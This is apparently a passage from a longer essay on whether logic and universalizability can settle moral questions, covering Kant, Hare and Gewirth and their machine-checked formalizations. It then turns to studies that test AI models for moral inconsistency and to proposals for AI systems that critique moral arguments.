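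### Maxims that get the wrong result

The test also has to sort maxims correctly. It gives a false positive when a wrong maxim passes, and a false negative when an innocent one fails.

Some wrong acts of violence can pass the test. Suppose a mother kills a child who cries a lot at night so she can sleep. Killing doesn't depend on a shared practice as promising does, so it would still be possible if every mother did this, and the logical reading finds no contradiction. The practical reading does find one. Singh (2022) explains in *Automated Kantian Ethics* that the mother needs to be alive to sleep, and in the imagined world her own mother might have killed her as a baby. But Korsgaard admits that the practical reading doesn't work for someone who kills out of hatred or for revenge. That killer only wants the victim dead, and could still achieve this if everyone with the same purpose killed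 too. She thinks another of Kant's formulas, about respecting people's humanity, deals with such cases easily.

An example of a false negative is someone who swims at six in the morning to have the pool to herself. If everyone who wanted an empty pool came at six, it would be full, so her maxim defeats its own purpose although it is harmless. She could add a condition, such as "if the pool is usually empty then". *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* argues that repairs of this kind don't let wrong maxims through in other cases, provided that the conditions are appropriate, but we still need to know which conditions are.

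Liars can add conditions to their maxims too. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." So few people have this name that their lies wouldn't destroy trust in promises. *Formulating Maxims* proposes keeping names, dates and times out of maxims. But a liar with a scar on his left knee could still adopt the maxim of lying whenever he has such a scar, because that maxim contains no name, date or time.

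Kleingeld points out that Kant assumes everyone in the imagined world would know about the law. Lenders would then know that people with scarred knees lie. But if they can't see a borrower's knees, and very few people have the scar, they might keep lending. We want to rule out the maxim on the ground that the scar has nothing to do with whether the man may lie, but the test doesn't establish that.

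### What the computer proofs assume

Singh encoded Kant's formula in Isabelle/HOL, the proof checker that Parent and Benzmüller used on the mere addition paradox. Using the tool Nitpick, Singh found that the formula didn't follow from the underlying logic of obligation, and so added it as an axiom. The axiom was inconsistent if it covered maxims like "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", in which the circumstances already contain the act and the goal. Singh excluded such maxims and then used Nitpick to confirm that the system was consistent.

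Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, built another logic for the same formula. It includes rules about willing, such as that nobody wills both a thing and its opposite. Both systems also need facts about the world:

| Source | Conclusion | Facts the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Singh | Lying is wrong | A liar's goal requires someone to believe the lie, and nobody believes a falsehood that everyone tells |
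| Olson | Falsely promising to repay money for travel is wrong | Someone else wants travel money, a promise gets money only if the lender believes it, and lenders believe promises only if nobody makes false ones |
| Olson | Murdering a rival to get a job is wrong | Someone else wants the job, and murder secures it only if nobody murders you |
| Olson | Never helping anyone, so as to have more leisure, is wrong | Everyone wants leisure, and nobody can live without some help |

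None of these facts is a moral judgment, but one of them is false. Lenders believe many promises even though some borrowers lie. The assumption is also so strong that a single false promise by Olson's borrower, Karli, would destroy all trust. Her plan would defeat itself even if nobody else lied, so the proof reaches a contradiction without the universal law. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional violations, and that a better version would need words like "few" and "most".

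Singh also proved that the householder may lie to the murderer at the door. The proof follows a later argument by Korsgaard, who assumes that the murderer hides his intentions, so the householder is only lying to a liar. Singh entered assumptions about what the murderer and the householder believe, but according to a note in the proof, they are too weak to produce a prohibition and the proof doesn't use them. The computer therefore confirmed that Singh's system permits the lie, but not Korsgaard's reasons for permitting it. Korsgaard accepts that her argument doesn't cover a murderer who announces his purpose. She thinks the householder should then refuse to answer, but in Kant's version of the story he can't avoid answering.

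Singh ran eight tests on the new system and two others. The new system passed all eight, an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the logic without Kant's formula passed none. But Singh drew the tests partly from moral intuition. One requires the system to be able to prohibit natural acts, such as killing. If we choose a formalization because it gives the verdicts we expect, its agreement with those verdicts isn't independent evidence that they are right.

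### Hare's debtor

Hare wanted to get results like Kant's from the meaning of the word "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he thought moral judgments are universalizable and prescriptive. On his view, someone who sincerely says that a person ought to do something must want the person to do it, and this desire must override the speaker's other desires.

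Hare's example involves three people. A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law lets creditors collect their debts by putting debtors in prison. If B only says "I will put A in prison", there may be nothing to say to him. But suppose he says that he ought to. The argument then runs:

1. B says that he ought to imprison A to collect the debt.
2. By universalizability, any creditor in the same position ought to do the same, so C ought to imprison B.
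3. By prescriptivity, B must want C to imprison him.
4. B doesn't want this.
5. So B can't sincerely accept (1).

Steps (2) and (3) follow from (1) if Hare is right about "ought" and the two debts don't differ in any relevant way. Step (4) is a fact about B's preferences, and without it there is no conflict. B can consistently hold that every creditor should imprison his debtors, and that his own creditor should therefore imprison him.

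Even if the argument succeeds, B only has to stop saying that he ought to imprison A. It doesn't follow that he ought not to imprison A, and he could still do so without claiming any moral justification.

Hare thought the argument also works if B owes nothing. B's principle still implies that someone should put him in prison if he is ever in A's situation, and he probably can't sincerely want that either. But this requires B to care about what happens to him in a situation he may never be in.

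### The fanatic

Some people would accept the result for themselves. Suppose B believes debtors deserve to suffer, and holds this ideal so strongly that he is willing to go to prison for his own debt. Hare called such a person a fanatic, and conceded in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that his argument doesn't work against fanatics, since B has applied his principle to himself without contradiction.

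Hare later tried to answer the fanatic in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that thinking of a situation as one I might be in already involves giving weight to the preferences I would have there. Someone making a moral judgment has to consider everyone's situation in this way, and so has to give equal weight to equally strong preferences, whoever has them. On this view, an ideal counts only as one more preference, so a fanatic who lets his ideal override stronger or more widespread desires is a kind of egoist.

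This argument leads to a form of utilitarianism on which we should satisfy preferences as much as possible. This theory doesn't guarantee that the debtors go free. Suppose that ten debtors each want to avoid prison with a strength of 8, and one fanatic wants them all imprisoned with a strength of 50. The debtors' preferences outweigh the fanatic's by 80 to 50. If there are two such fanatics, their preferences outweigh the debtors' by 100 to 80, and the theory implies that all ten debtors should go to prison.

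Hare's answer also assumes much more than universalizability. B can grant that the same principle applies to everyone and still deny that he has to give everyone's preferences equal weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether Hare can prove that the logic of "ought" and "I" requires equal weight. Hare accepted that people can escape the argument by declining to make moral judgments.

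### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

Gewirth tried to close that escape by starting from something that nobody who acts can deny. His conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, says that we must act in accord with other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as our own. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, list the main steps, which each agent is supposed to go through:

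1. I act for some purpose that I have freely chosen.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods, at least for me.
5. So I have a right to my freedom and well-being.
6. So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

"Good" in (2) means only that I value the purpose enough to pursue it, so the early steps make no moral claim. The right in (5) is a claim right, which means other people are obliged not to interfere.

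The step from (4) to (5) is the hardest to accept. Suppose two divers are trapped underwater with a single tank, which holds enough air for only one of them. Each needs the tank to achieve any purpose, and each will fight for it. But neither has to believe that the other is obliged to leave it alone. A defender of Gewirth could reply that a diver who thinks the other is permitted to take the tank is accepting the loss of something she regards as indispensable. But she can do everything possible to prevent that loss without thinking that the other diver would be wrong to take the tank.

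The step from (5) to (6) uses universalizability. If I have the right because I am an agent, then every other agent has it for the same reason. This step is much more plausible, but it has no effect on someone who never accepted (5).

### Gewirth's argument in a proof checker

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded the argument in Isabelle/HOL. Because Gewirth's reasoning is in the first person, they combined a logic of obligation with David Kaplan's logic for words like "I", in which a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone says it. An ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. The proof would be worthless if its axioms were inconsistent, but Nitpick found a model in which they are all true, so they are consistent.

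To make the argument valid, they had to add premises that Gewirth hadn't stated and change one that he had. The disputed part now goes roughly like this:

- I necessarily regard my freedom and well-being as good.
- If I necessarily regard something as good, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case. (Added)
- So it ought to be the case that I have freedom and well-being.
- Whatever ought to be the case ought to be possible. (Changed from "ought implies can")
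- My having freedom and well-being is possible if, and only if, nobody interferes with it. (Added)
- So nobody ought to interfere with it, which means that I have a right to it.

The word "ought" first appears in the second line, a premise that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller introduce as a claim about what an agent is committed to pursuing. But the formula doesn't specify who has the obligation. One comment in their code explains it as "I ought to pursue my FWB" (freedom and well-being), and the next describes an obligation directed at others. A diver could accept that she ought to pursue her own survival and still deny that the other diver ought to let her survive. If she rejects the second line, she can accept every inference in the computer's proof and still reject Gewirth's conclusion.

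*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) says that automated provers helped to reveal and fix some minor issues in Gewirth's argument. The repairs may be logically minor, but the second line contains most of what Gewirth's critics would want him to prove. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller don't claim otherwise, since they aimed to show that a computer can represent such a theory, not to defend it.

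*Safety without alignment* (2023) relies more heavily on the result. It says that if we accept Gewirth's argument, his principle binds any human or artificial general intelligence that acts with purpose and reasons rationally. It also proposes using the formal proof to build AI systems that have a morality, though it describes much of this as a research plan. The machine-checked proof makes it easier to see what such a system would have to accept, but doesn't show that rejecting the added premises would be irrational.

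### Which differences matter

All three arguments require us to decide which cases count as the same. No two cases are alike in every way, so someone who wants to treat them differently can always find a difference. B might say that he should imprison A because A has blue eyes, but that C shouldn't imprison B because B has brown eyes. His principle, "creditors should imprison blue-eyed debtors", applies to everyone and mentions no individual. Our view that eye color is irrelevant to whether someone should go to prison seems to be a moral judgment. If so, consistency can't give us moral conclusions unless we already accept some.

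The same problem arises in describing an act. Olson notes that if we described Karli's murder of her rival as destroying a collection of cells, the maxim might pass Kant's test. Singh discusses a man whose maxim is that, being a man, he will marry another man to share his life with him. Critics say that this maxim fails the test because sexual reproduction would stop if all men followed it. Kantians often answer that the man's real maxim is to marry the person he loves, which passes. To find the right description, we need to understand why people marry, and neither computer system does this for itself.

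Kantians can reply that a maxim should contain only the person's real reasons. The liar with the scarred knee lies because he wants money, not because of his scar, so the scar has no place in his maxim. This excludes many artificial exceptions without a list of morally relevant features. But a bigot may really treat someone's race as a reason, and then his maxim has to include it. Korsgaard rejects a maxim about killing babies that weigh less than six pounds, because a baby's weight isn't recognizable as a reason for killing it. Most of us would agree, but we would already be judging what can count as a reason.

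Hare has a better reply, because he lets people propose any difference and then tests it. If B says that eye color matters, he must want creditors to imprison him if he had blue eyes and couldn't pay. He almost certainly doesn't want that, so he has to give up the distinction. Hare doesn't need to assume in advance that eye color is irrelevant, and he can apply the same test to any other difference B proposes, such as height or place of birth.

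This is a good way to expose excuses that people don't really believe. It also explains how people with different moral views can agree that a distinction is arbitrary. But it relies on B's preferences, as the original argument did. A fanatic who hates blue-eyed people might sincerely want to go to prison if he were one of them. And B might say he doesn't care what would happen to him if his eyes were a different color, since they will always be brown. Hare would call this imprudent, but it isn't a contradiction.

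Ido Geiger raises a related objection to Kant. He denies that a formal test can produce moral permissions and prohibitions without any moral knowledge as input, and he thinks that people who apply the test don't ordinarily learn anything new. *Defending the traditional interpretations of Kant's Formula of a Law of Nature* replies that if we ought to act only on maxims that we can will as laws of nature, then any maxim we can't will in this way is impermissible, whether or not we already knew it was. This is correct, so Kant's test could teach us something. But the reply assumes that we ought to follow the test, and someone who doubts this can accept the rest of the argument.

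### What is left of the hope

Universalizability and logic can't prove that any act is wrong. Someone who believes that no act is ever wrong treats all similar cases alike, however we decide which cases are similar, and her view contains no contradiction. If logic and universalizability implied that false promises are wrong, her view would be inconsistent.

Kant would say that she fails a further requirement of reason, and Hare would say that she has declined to make moral judgments that prescribe anything. Only Gewirth claims that she contradicts herself just by acting, and his argument depends on the step from needing freedom to having a right to it.

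Universalizability is more useful once someone has made a moral judgment. Suppose B complains that C would wrong him by imprisoning him for debt. If B agrees that his debt doesn't differ from A's in any way that matters, he has to accept that he would wrong A by imprisoning him. This version of the argument doesn't depend on what B wants, so it works even if he is a fanatic. He can avoid the conclusion only by withdrawing his complaint against C or by naming a relevant difference between the debts. We can check that he has no other consistent option, but not whether his complaint was justified.

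## Testing AI systems for moral inconsistency

We can show that B is inconsistent about imprisoning debtors without knowing whether imprisoning them is wrong. Researchers test AI systems in a similar way, by asking them related moral questions and looking for answers that can't all be right.

### Checks that need no answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave this kind of test a general form. They had in mind AI systems that might one day outperform every human judge, so that nobody could grade their answers one at a time. Suppose a tester asks questions *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, whose true answers *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ are unknown. A consistency check relies on a rule:

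If P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), then Q(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ).

A person can verify that a relation P holds between the questions. When P holds, another relation, Q, must hold between the true answers. If the system's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't show which one.

For example, a team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. A system that gives a team a 50 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of getting through the group stage has therefore made at least one bad forecast. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early language model from OpenAI, to make bail decisions about 1,560 suspects. They then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases, the model denied a suspect bail but granted it when the record was worse. We can tell that the model made a mistake in these cases without knowing who deserved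 bail.

We can build similar checks for moral questions. Suppose a system has told us whether the surgeon may cut up the young man to save five patients, and we ask a related question:

| Related question | What must be true of the answers | What the check assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong for the surgeon to cut him up? | Exactly one of the two answers is "yes" | "Wrong" means "not permissible" |
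| May the surgeon do it on a Tuesday instead of a Monday? | Both answers are the same | The day of the week is morally irrelevant |
| May the surgeon do it to save only four patients? | If the answer for five is "no", so is the answer for four | Saving fewer people can't make the killing easier to justify |

The check on "wrong" and "permissible" depends only on what the words mean. The checks on the day and the number of patients depend on moral judgments that nearly everyone shares. We couldn't build a check by replacing the young man with someone who volunteers to die, because many people think consent makes a difference.

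The checks also assume that moral questions have true answers. Someone who denies this can still conclude that the system's answers are inconsistent, but not that one of them is false.

Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. A system that judged every act permissible would pass all three. Fluri and colleagues point out that one violation shows a system is inconsistent, but a system may still be inconsistent when testers find none. The number of failures found also depends on how testers look for them. When they tested a superhuman chess program, Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious failures by using a search method to find positions that would confuse it as by choosing positions at random.

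### Contradictions in written answers

People who ask an AI system for moral advice usually get a paragraph or more, and such answers are harder to compare than "yes" and "no". In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions in these longer answers by translating them into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory and permissible.

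The researchers tested three small models that anyone can download: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In one of the four scenarios, a woman with late-stage dementia wakes up every morning asking for her husband. He died five years ago, but her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts emphasizing duties, three emphasizing consequences and three emphasizing character, meant to bring out deontological, utilitarian and virtue-ethical reasoning respectively. Each model answered all 36 prompts, giving 108 answers. Human annotators and software agents built on Google's Gemini models translated the answers into logic. For each scenario and type of reasoning, the researchers then compared each model's three answers in pairs.

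The highest contradiction rate, 78 percent, comes from a single scenario. When the prompts about the mother emphasized duties, 7 of the 9 pairs of answers conflicted. Across all four scenarios, the researchers' tables imply conflicts in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics, or about 18 percent overall. Nokhiz and colleagues report averages of 22 percent for utilitarianism and about 14 percent for virtue ethics, but their figures for individual scenarios average 19 and 8 percent.

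Even these counts may be too high. One prompt about the mother asks whether it is morally correct to lie to her, and another asks whether it is morally correct to tell her the truth. A model could answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other without contradicting itself. Llama did neither. It answered the question about lying by saying that moral correctness depends on motivations and consequences, and the question about telling the truth by saying that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. The translation turned these answers into two statements:

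- The choice is morally correct if, and only if, the decision rests on motivations and consequences.
- The choice is morally correct if, and only if, one ought to weigh honesty against harm and consider the long-term effects.

The two statements are logically consistent, because both are true if the choice is correct and both conditions hold. Nokhiz and colleagues treat them as conflicting because the two conditions don't mean the same thing. Llama had also written only that correctness "depends on" these conditions, which is much weaker than "if, and only if".

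All three pairs of Llama's answers to these prompts counted as conflicting. This couldn't have happened if the answers had differed only about whether the lie was permissible, because that question has just two possible verdicts, so at least two of three definite answers would have agreed.

Another example is closer to a real contradiction. A library manager has to choose between expanding busy branches and supporting small ones. Llama generated one answer in which supporting the small branches was "morally justifiable" and "morally correct", and another in which favoring the busy branches could be justifiable. The translation turned the first answer into an obligation to support the small branches, which rules out favoring the busy ones. If the first answer means only that supporting the small branches is permissible, the two answers are compatible. A computer can check whether the translated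 statements conflict, but a person has to judge whether they match the original answers.

### Retelling the same quarrel

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, avoided most of this translation by giving models a fixed list of verdicts. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B each had to choose one of five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other person was, everyone was, no one was, or more information was needed. The researchers then changed the posts or the instructions and asked again.

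| What the researchers changed | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs on the same post) | 8.3 percent |
| A minor detail or sentence | 7.5 percent |
| A remark suggesting who was to blame | 10.8 percent |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3 percent |
| The order of the verdict and the explanation | 22.8 percent |
| Where the instructions appeared in the prompt | 22.5 percent |

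Minor edits changed the model's verdict about as often as rerunning the model did. If a quarrel has one correct verdict, the model was wrong at least once whenever its verdict changed, but chance alone could explain the change.

Some of the other changes may not be mistakes. One added remark, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way," is new evidence about the narrator, so a different verdict could be right.

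A change in point of view is harder to assess. Telling the story in the third person doesn't change what happened, so universalizability seems to require the same verdict. But a sensible listener might trust the story less from someone involved in the quarrel than from an outsider, in which case the two versions provide different evidence about what happened.

No such excuse applies when the verdict depends on where the instructions appear or whether the explanation comes first, because neither gives the model any information about the quarrel. These are the clearest errors in the study, although the researchers measured them on only 100 unaltered posts. In a larger test of such prompt changes, four models designed to reason at length before answering still changed their verdicts 19.4 percent of the time.

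### Newer models

More recent models can also fail simple checks. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed that action. A model with a settled view should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

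Huang measured bias toward one answer over the other on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning turned off, scored −0.91, a very strong bias toward "no". This was partly because "no" was listed second.

GPT-5.6-Luna scored −0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it would have passed. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and balanced what each letter stood for and which option came first. With these changes, the model showed a bias of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question asked about, the largest in the group. Its original score may have been near zero because a bias toward the word "no" canceled this one.

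Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the answers. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3 percent of them. The decisions also closely matched the models' earlier numerical ratings of the same actions. This suggests that many of the models have fairly stable responses to these dilemmas, which yes-or-no questions measure badly. A failed check proves that at least one answer was wrong, but the format of the question may have caused the error.

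The format can affect other measures of moral reasoning too. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, tested three leading models against checklists of moral considerations written by philosophers. The models scored 68 to 72 percent on open-ended answers, but when they wrote their own checklists, they covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' lists.

Rankings are a more demanding test of consistency because many answers have to fit together. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had models pick the worse act in every pair drawn from seven kinds of wrongdoing, including physical harm, disloyalty and disrespect for authority. A model's choices across the 21 pairs fit a single ranking only if they are transitive.

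The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off. In 36 of 60 sets of choices, the model's preferences fit a single ranking. This is far better than chance. There are 7! ways to rank seven acts and 2²¹ ways to choose between the pairs, so random choices would fit a ranking with probability

7!/2²¹ = 5,040/2,097,152 ≈ 0.24 percent.

But the rankings were unstable. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the order of the two descriptions in every pair, the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging each model's choices over all its sets hid this instability. Four of the five models then appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad, but for three of those four, it didn't match the ranking from any individual set.

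Even a perfectly stable ranking wouldn't show that a model was weighing moral considerations. A model that always picked the longer description would also produce such a ranking, as long as no two descriptions were the same length.

Other tests have found more stability. *ABHBench* (2026) reports that the order of options had no significant effect on most models, although it significantly affected OpenAI's o3 in 9.6 percent of scenarios. According to *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), eight models mostly kept identifying the same moral considerations when prompts included irrelevant details, emotional distractions or an unrelated conversation.

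Models can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models ten dilemmas in two wordings. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten. But without extended reasoning, the models disagreed on 21 of the full set of 100 scenarios. If each scenario has one right verdict, the five models made at least 21 mistakes between them, so at least one model made five or more. Ten pairs are too few to measure a model's consistency precisely, and even a perfect score on them wouldn't show which model to trust on the other scenarios.

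### Training a model to be more consistent

Developers might respond to failed checks by training their models to be more consistent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) examines whether a model that became more consistent after training on moral arguments also improved its judgments in other ways.

The researchers began with 185 dilemmas that a larger model had extracted from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. The larger model also wrote the facts of each dilemma and its two competing duties as logical formulas. The researchers then checked each dilemma with a solver, a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together. They kept the 156 dilemmas in which the solver found the facts consistent with each duty separately but not with both.

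This shows that the formulas conflict, but the duties in the novel may still be compatible. The larger model had instructions to make the two duties mutually exclusive when possible, for example by writing one as X and the other as "not X", so it could create a conflict that the story didn't contain. The example in those instructions, about a man who steals bread for a starving child, would fail the solver's test. It lists the theft among the facts, so the duty not to steal is already inconsistent with them.

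A small model, Gemma-4 4B, then wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from each of five ethical perspectives. It compared the arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded it for writing the kind of argument it preferred. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the model before and after training on moral problems from other sources:

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3 percent | 6.6 percent |
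| Sides with the narrator whichever person tells the story | 45.3 percent | 44.0 percent |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2 percent | 7.5 percent |
| Chooses the right moral for a fable | 56.5 percent | 53.4 percent |

The model became much less sensitive to the order of the options, but it didn't improve on the other tests. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that a consistent judgment may still be invalid, because it may reflect the user's assumptions or differ from the expected answer.

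Their test of siding with the narrator is also a consistency check. If only one person in a quarrel can be in the right, a model that sides with each person when that person narrates has made at least one mistake. So the training greatly improved the model on one consistency check but hardly at all on another.

The evidence that the model's moral judgment got worse is weaker. The fable test's answer key gives the accepted moral of each fable, which may not be true, so a model could become worse at interpreting fables without becoming worse at ethics. The model also graded its own answers for whether they accepted the user's framing. When a larger model graded the same answers, the rate of acceptance still rose after training, from 54.3 to 58.6 percent, but the two graders gave very different rates. The researchers trained only one small model, although two variations of the training produced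 the same overall pattern.

Prompting can have similar side effects. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave the untrained model four examples chosen to discourage it from siding with narrators. The share of cases in which it sided with both people fell from 45.3 to 26.8 percent, but the share in which it accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2 to 29.0 percent. Fluri and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2023 when they instructed GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. Serious conflicts between its forecasts for an event and for the event not happening fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but those between its forecasts for different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

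If developers train models to pass a particular check, passing it becomes weaker evidence of good judgment. Suppose that half of all AI systems have good moral judgment, and that good systems pass a check 95 percent of the time and poor ones 40 percent of the time. The probability that a system that passes is good is then

0.95/(0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 70 percent.

Now suppose that developers train the poor systems until they pass 90 percent of the time, without improving their judgment in any other way. The probability falls to

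0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 percent,

which is hardly better than the 50 percent we started with. A violation would still prove that at least one answer was wrong, provided that the rule behind the check is correct. To learn much from a pass, testers would need checks that the developers hadn't trained the system on.

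## AI systems that look for flaws in moral arguments

An AI system can pass every consistency check its testers devise and still give false moral verdicts. Some philosophers would therefore have AI find errors in people's moral reasoning instead, and let those people draw their own conclusions. Because the system would offer no moral verdicts, users would only need to judge whether the errors it reported were real.

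### A Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose an AI system that looks for flaws in moral arguments. They reject the idea that a machine should decide what is right and people should obey. They also reject a milder version, in which users rank their values and a machine recommends whatever fits the ranking. Users could accept the advice without understanding how it follows from their values, and they would have little reason to question the values themselves.

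Their assistant would hold a conversation instead. The user gives the first answer to a moral question and makes the final decision. In between, the assistant asks questions such as "What makes you think that?" and "Is this your last reason?" Suppose a user believes that the surgeon must kill the young man to save five patients. The assistant might question her like this:

| What it checks | What it might ask her |
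|---|---|
| Facts | What evidence do you have that nobody would find out? |
| Concepts | What do you mean by the "best" outcome? |
| Logic | Does your conclusion follow from your reasons, and do any of your reasons conflict? |
| Plausibility | Do you know that hardly anyone shares this view? |
| Her own condition | Have you slept and eaten enough to make an important decision? |

Lara and Deckers include the question about plausibility because they think pure logic can lead to foolish conclusions. They want the assistant to warn users who stray far from common sense, but not to favor common sense itself.

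People can learn from a critic without trusting it. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai imagine a biologist whose colleague often jokes that she messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. She knows he was joking, but she doesn't have to rely on him because she can check the statistics herself. Landes and colleagues therefore prefer Socratic assistants to systems that give moral advice, which people would have to take on authority. They add that this way, we can learn only what our own knowledge, ability and patience allow us to check. A user can confirm that two of her statements conflict, but if the assistant told her that her verdict on the surgeon was false, she would have nothing like the biologist's data to check.

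### Whether the assistant can be neutral

Lara and Deckers want the assistant to have no built-in ethical perspective. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) describes this as neutrality about substantive values. The assistant would enforce only procedural standards, such as consistency, clear concepts and factual accuracy. One objection is that it might just train people to argue better for any conclusion. Lara replies that many widely accepted moral positions would fail the procedural tests, but concedes that several incompatible positions could pass them.

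Checking the procedure of moral reasoning is hard to separate from judging its substance, as one of Lara and Deckers's examples shows. Someone justifies one action by saying that it serves the happiness of all, and another by saying that it respects a person, whatever the consequences. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to ask for a higher criterion that reconciles the two justifications. But Ross believed that we have several basic duties and no general rule for ranking them. The assistant would treat the lack of such a rule as a flaw, even though Ross's view contains no contradiction.

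Lara also holds that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal perspective that considers everyone's beliefs and interests equally. Hare derived a form of utilitarianism from a similar requirement. Someone who thinks parents owe more to their own children than to strangers might not accept such a requirement.

Designers could make the assistant more neutral by having it report only contradictions and factual errors. It then couldn't object to the view that lying is wrong except on Tuesdays, which is arbitrary but consistent. It would also still have to choose which assumption to challenge first, and Rossi points out in *The Maieutic Machine* that this choice isn't neutral.

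### Whether flaws are easier to recognize than correctness

AI safety researchers have a more general reason to be interested in critics, because they want people to be able to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. In one proposed method, called debate, two AI systems argue in front of a less capable judge. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives the key hypothesis behind debate, that in many fields, spotting what is wrong with a false statement may be easier than directly confirming a true one. If so, the debater who defends the truth should have an advantage. The paper cites a 2022 study in which people checking summaries found about 50 percent more flaws when they also saw AI-written critiques.

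Recchia and colleagues collected solutions to hard problems in fields such as medicine, law, mathematics and programming, and had experts mark the errors. The fields didn't include ethics. Even in medicine, the experts often disagreed about what was a flaw. Two reviewers with medical training read 2,383 sentences from AI-written arguments about surgery. At least one of them found fault with 1,077 sentences, and both found fault with 598 of those, or 56 percent.

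In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and other colleagues also tested whether simple methods help people judge an AI system's answers. In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They could discuss each question with an OpenAI model that had originally answered three of the four correctly.

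Participants were right 55 percent of the time before talking to the model and 71 percent afterward. They would have reached 75 percent by always accepting its original answer. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it helped on the questions the model had got wrong.

In the second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Some participants received extra guidance on how to do the research, but they did no better overall.

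These studies used models from 2023, and neither method included a critic to point out specific errors, so they don't refute the hypothesis about flaws. But they show that giving people more arguments may not make them better judges. We know this only because the questions had agreed answers, which let researchers calculate how often people were right. They couldn't have done that if the same people had discussed the surgeon case with a model.

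Recchia and colleagues also mention, in *FindTheFlaws*, a way debate could favor the wrong answer. An AI system may sometimes reach an answer by recognizing a complex pattern that it can't fully explain, as when it predicts the next word of a document. A less accurate answer might then be easier to defend. Moral verdicts could have the same problem. A person might correctly judge that the surgeon must not operate but be unable to say why, and a critic could then find real flaws in every reason she gave.

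### Three impossibility proofs by Claude

Inconsistency proofs look like a good task for an AI critic, because people can check the logic whether or not they trust the system. In 2026 a forum user asked Anthropic's Claude, in three separate sessions, to invent new impossibility proofs in ethics. The proofs passed a quick check, but the user didn't verify them carefully.

- **Moral uncertainty:** We can't escape Arrhenius's impossibility theorem by being unsure which moral theory is true. The user found this somewhat interesting but fairly obvious.
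- **Welfare and complaints:** Suppose we care both about maximizing welfare and about reducing the most severe complaints that individuals have. Then either our ranking of outcomes violates transitivity, or we can reduce it to a single scale. The user found this uninteresting because the definition of reducing complaints did all the work, and maximizing welfare played no part in the proof.
- **Aligned AI:** No AI agent can satisfy five reasonable-sounding conditions for good behavior. The user dismissed this as a trivial special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970.

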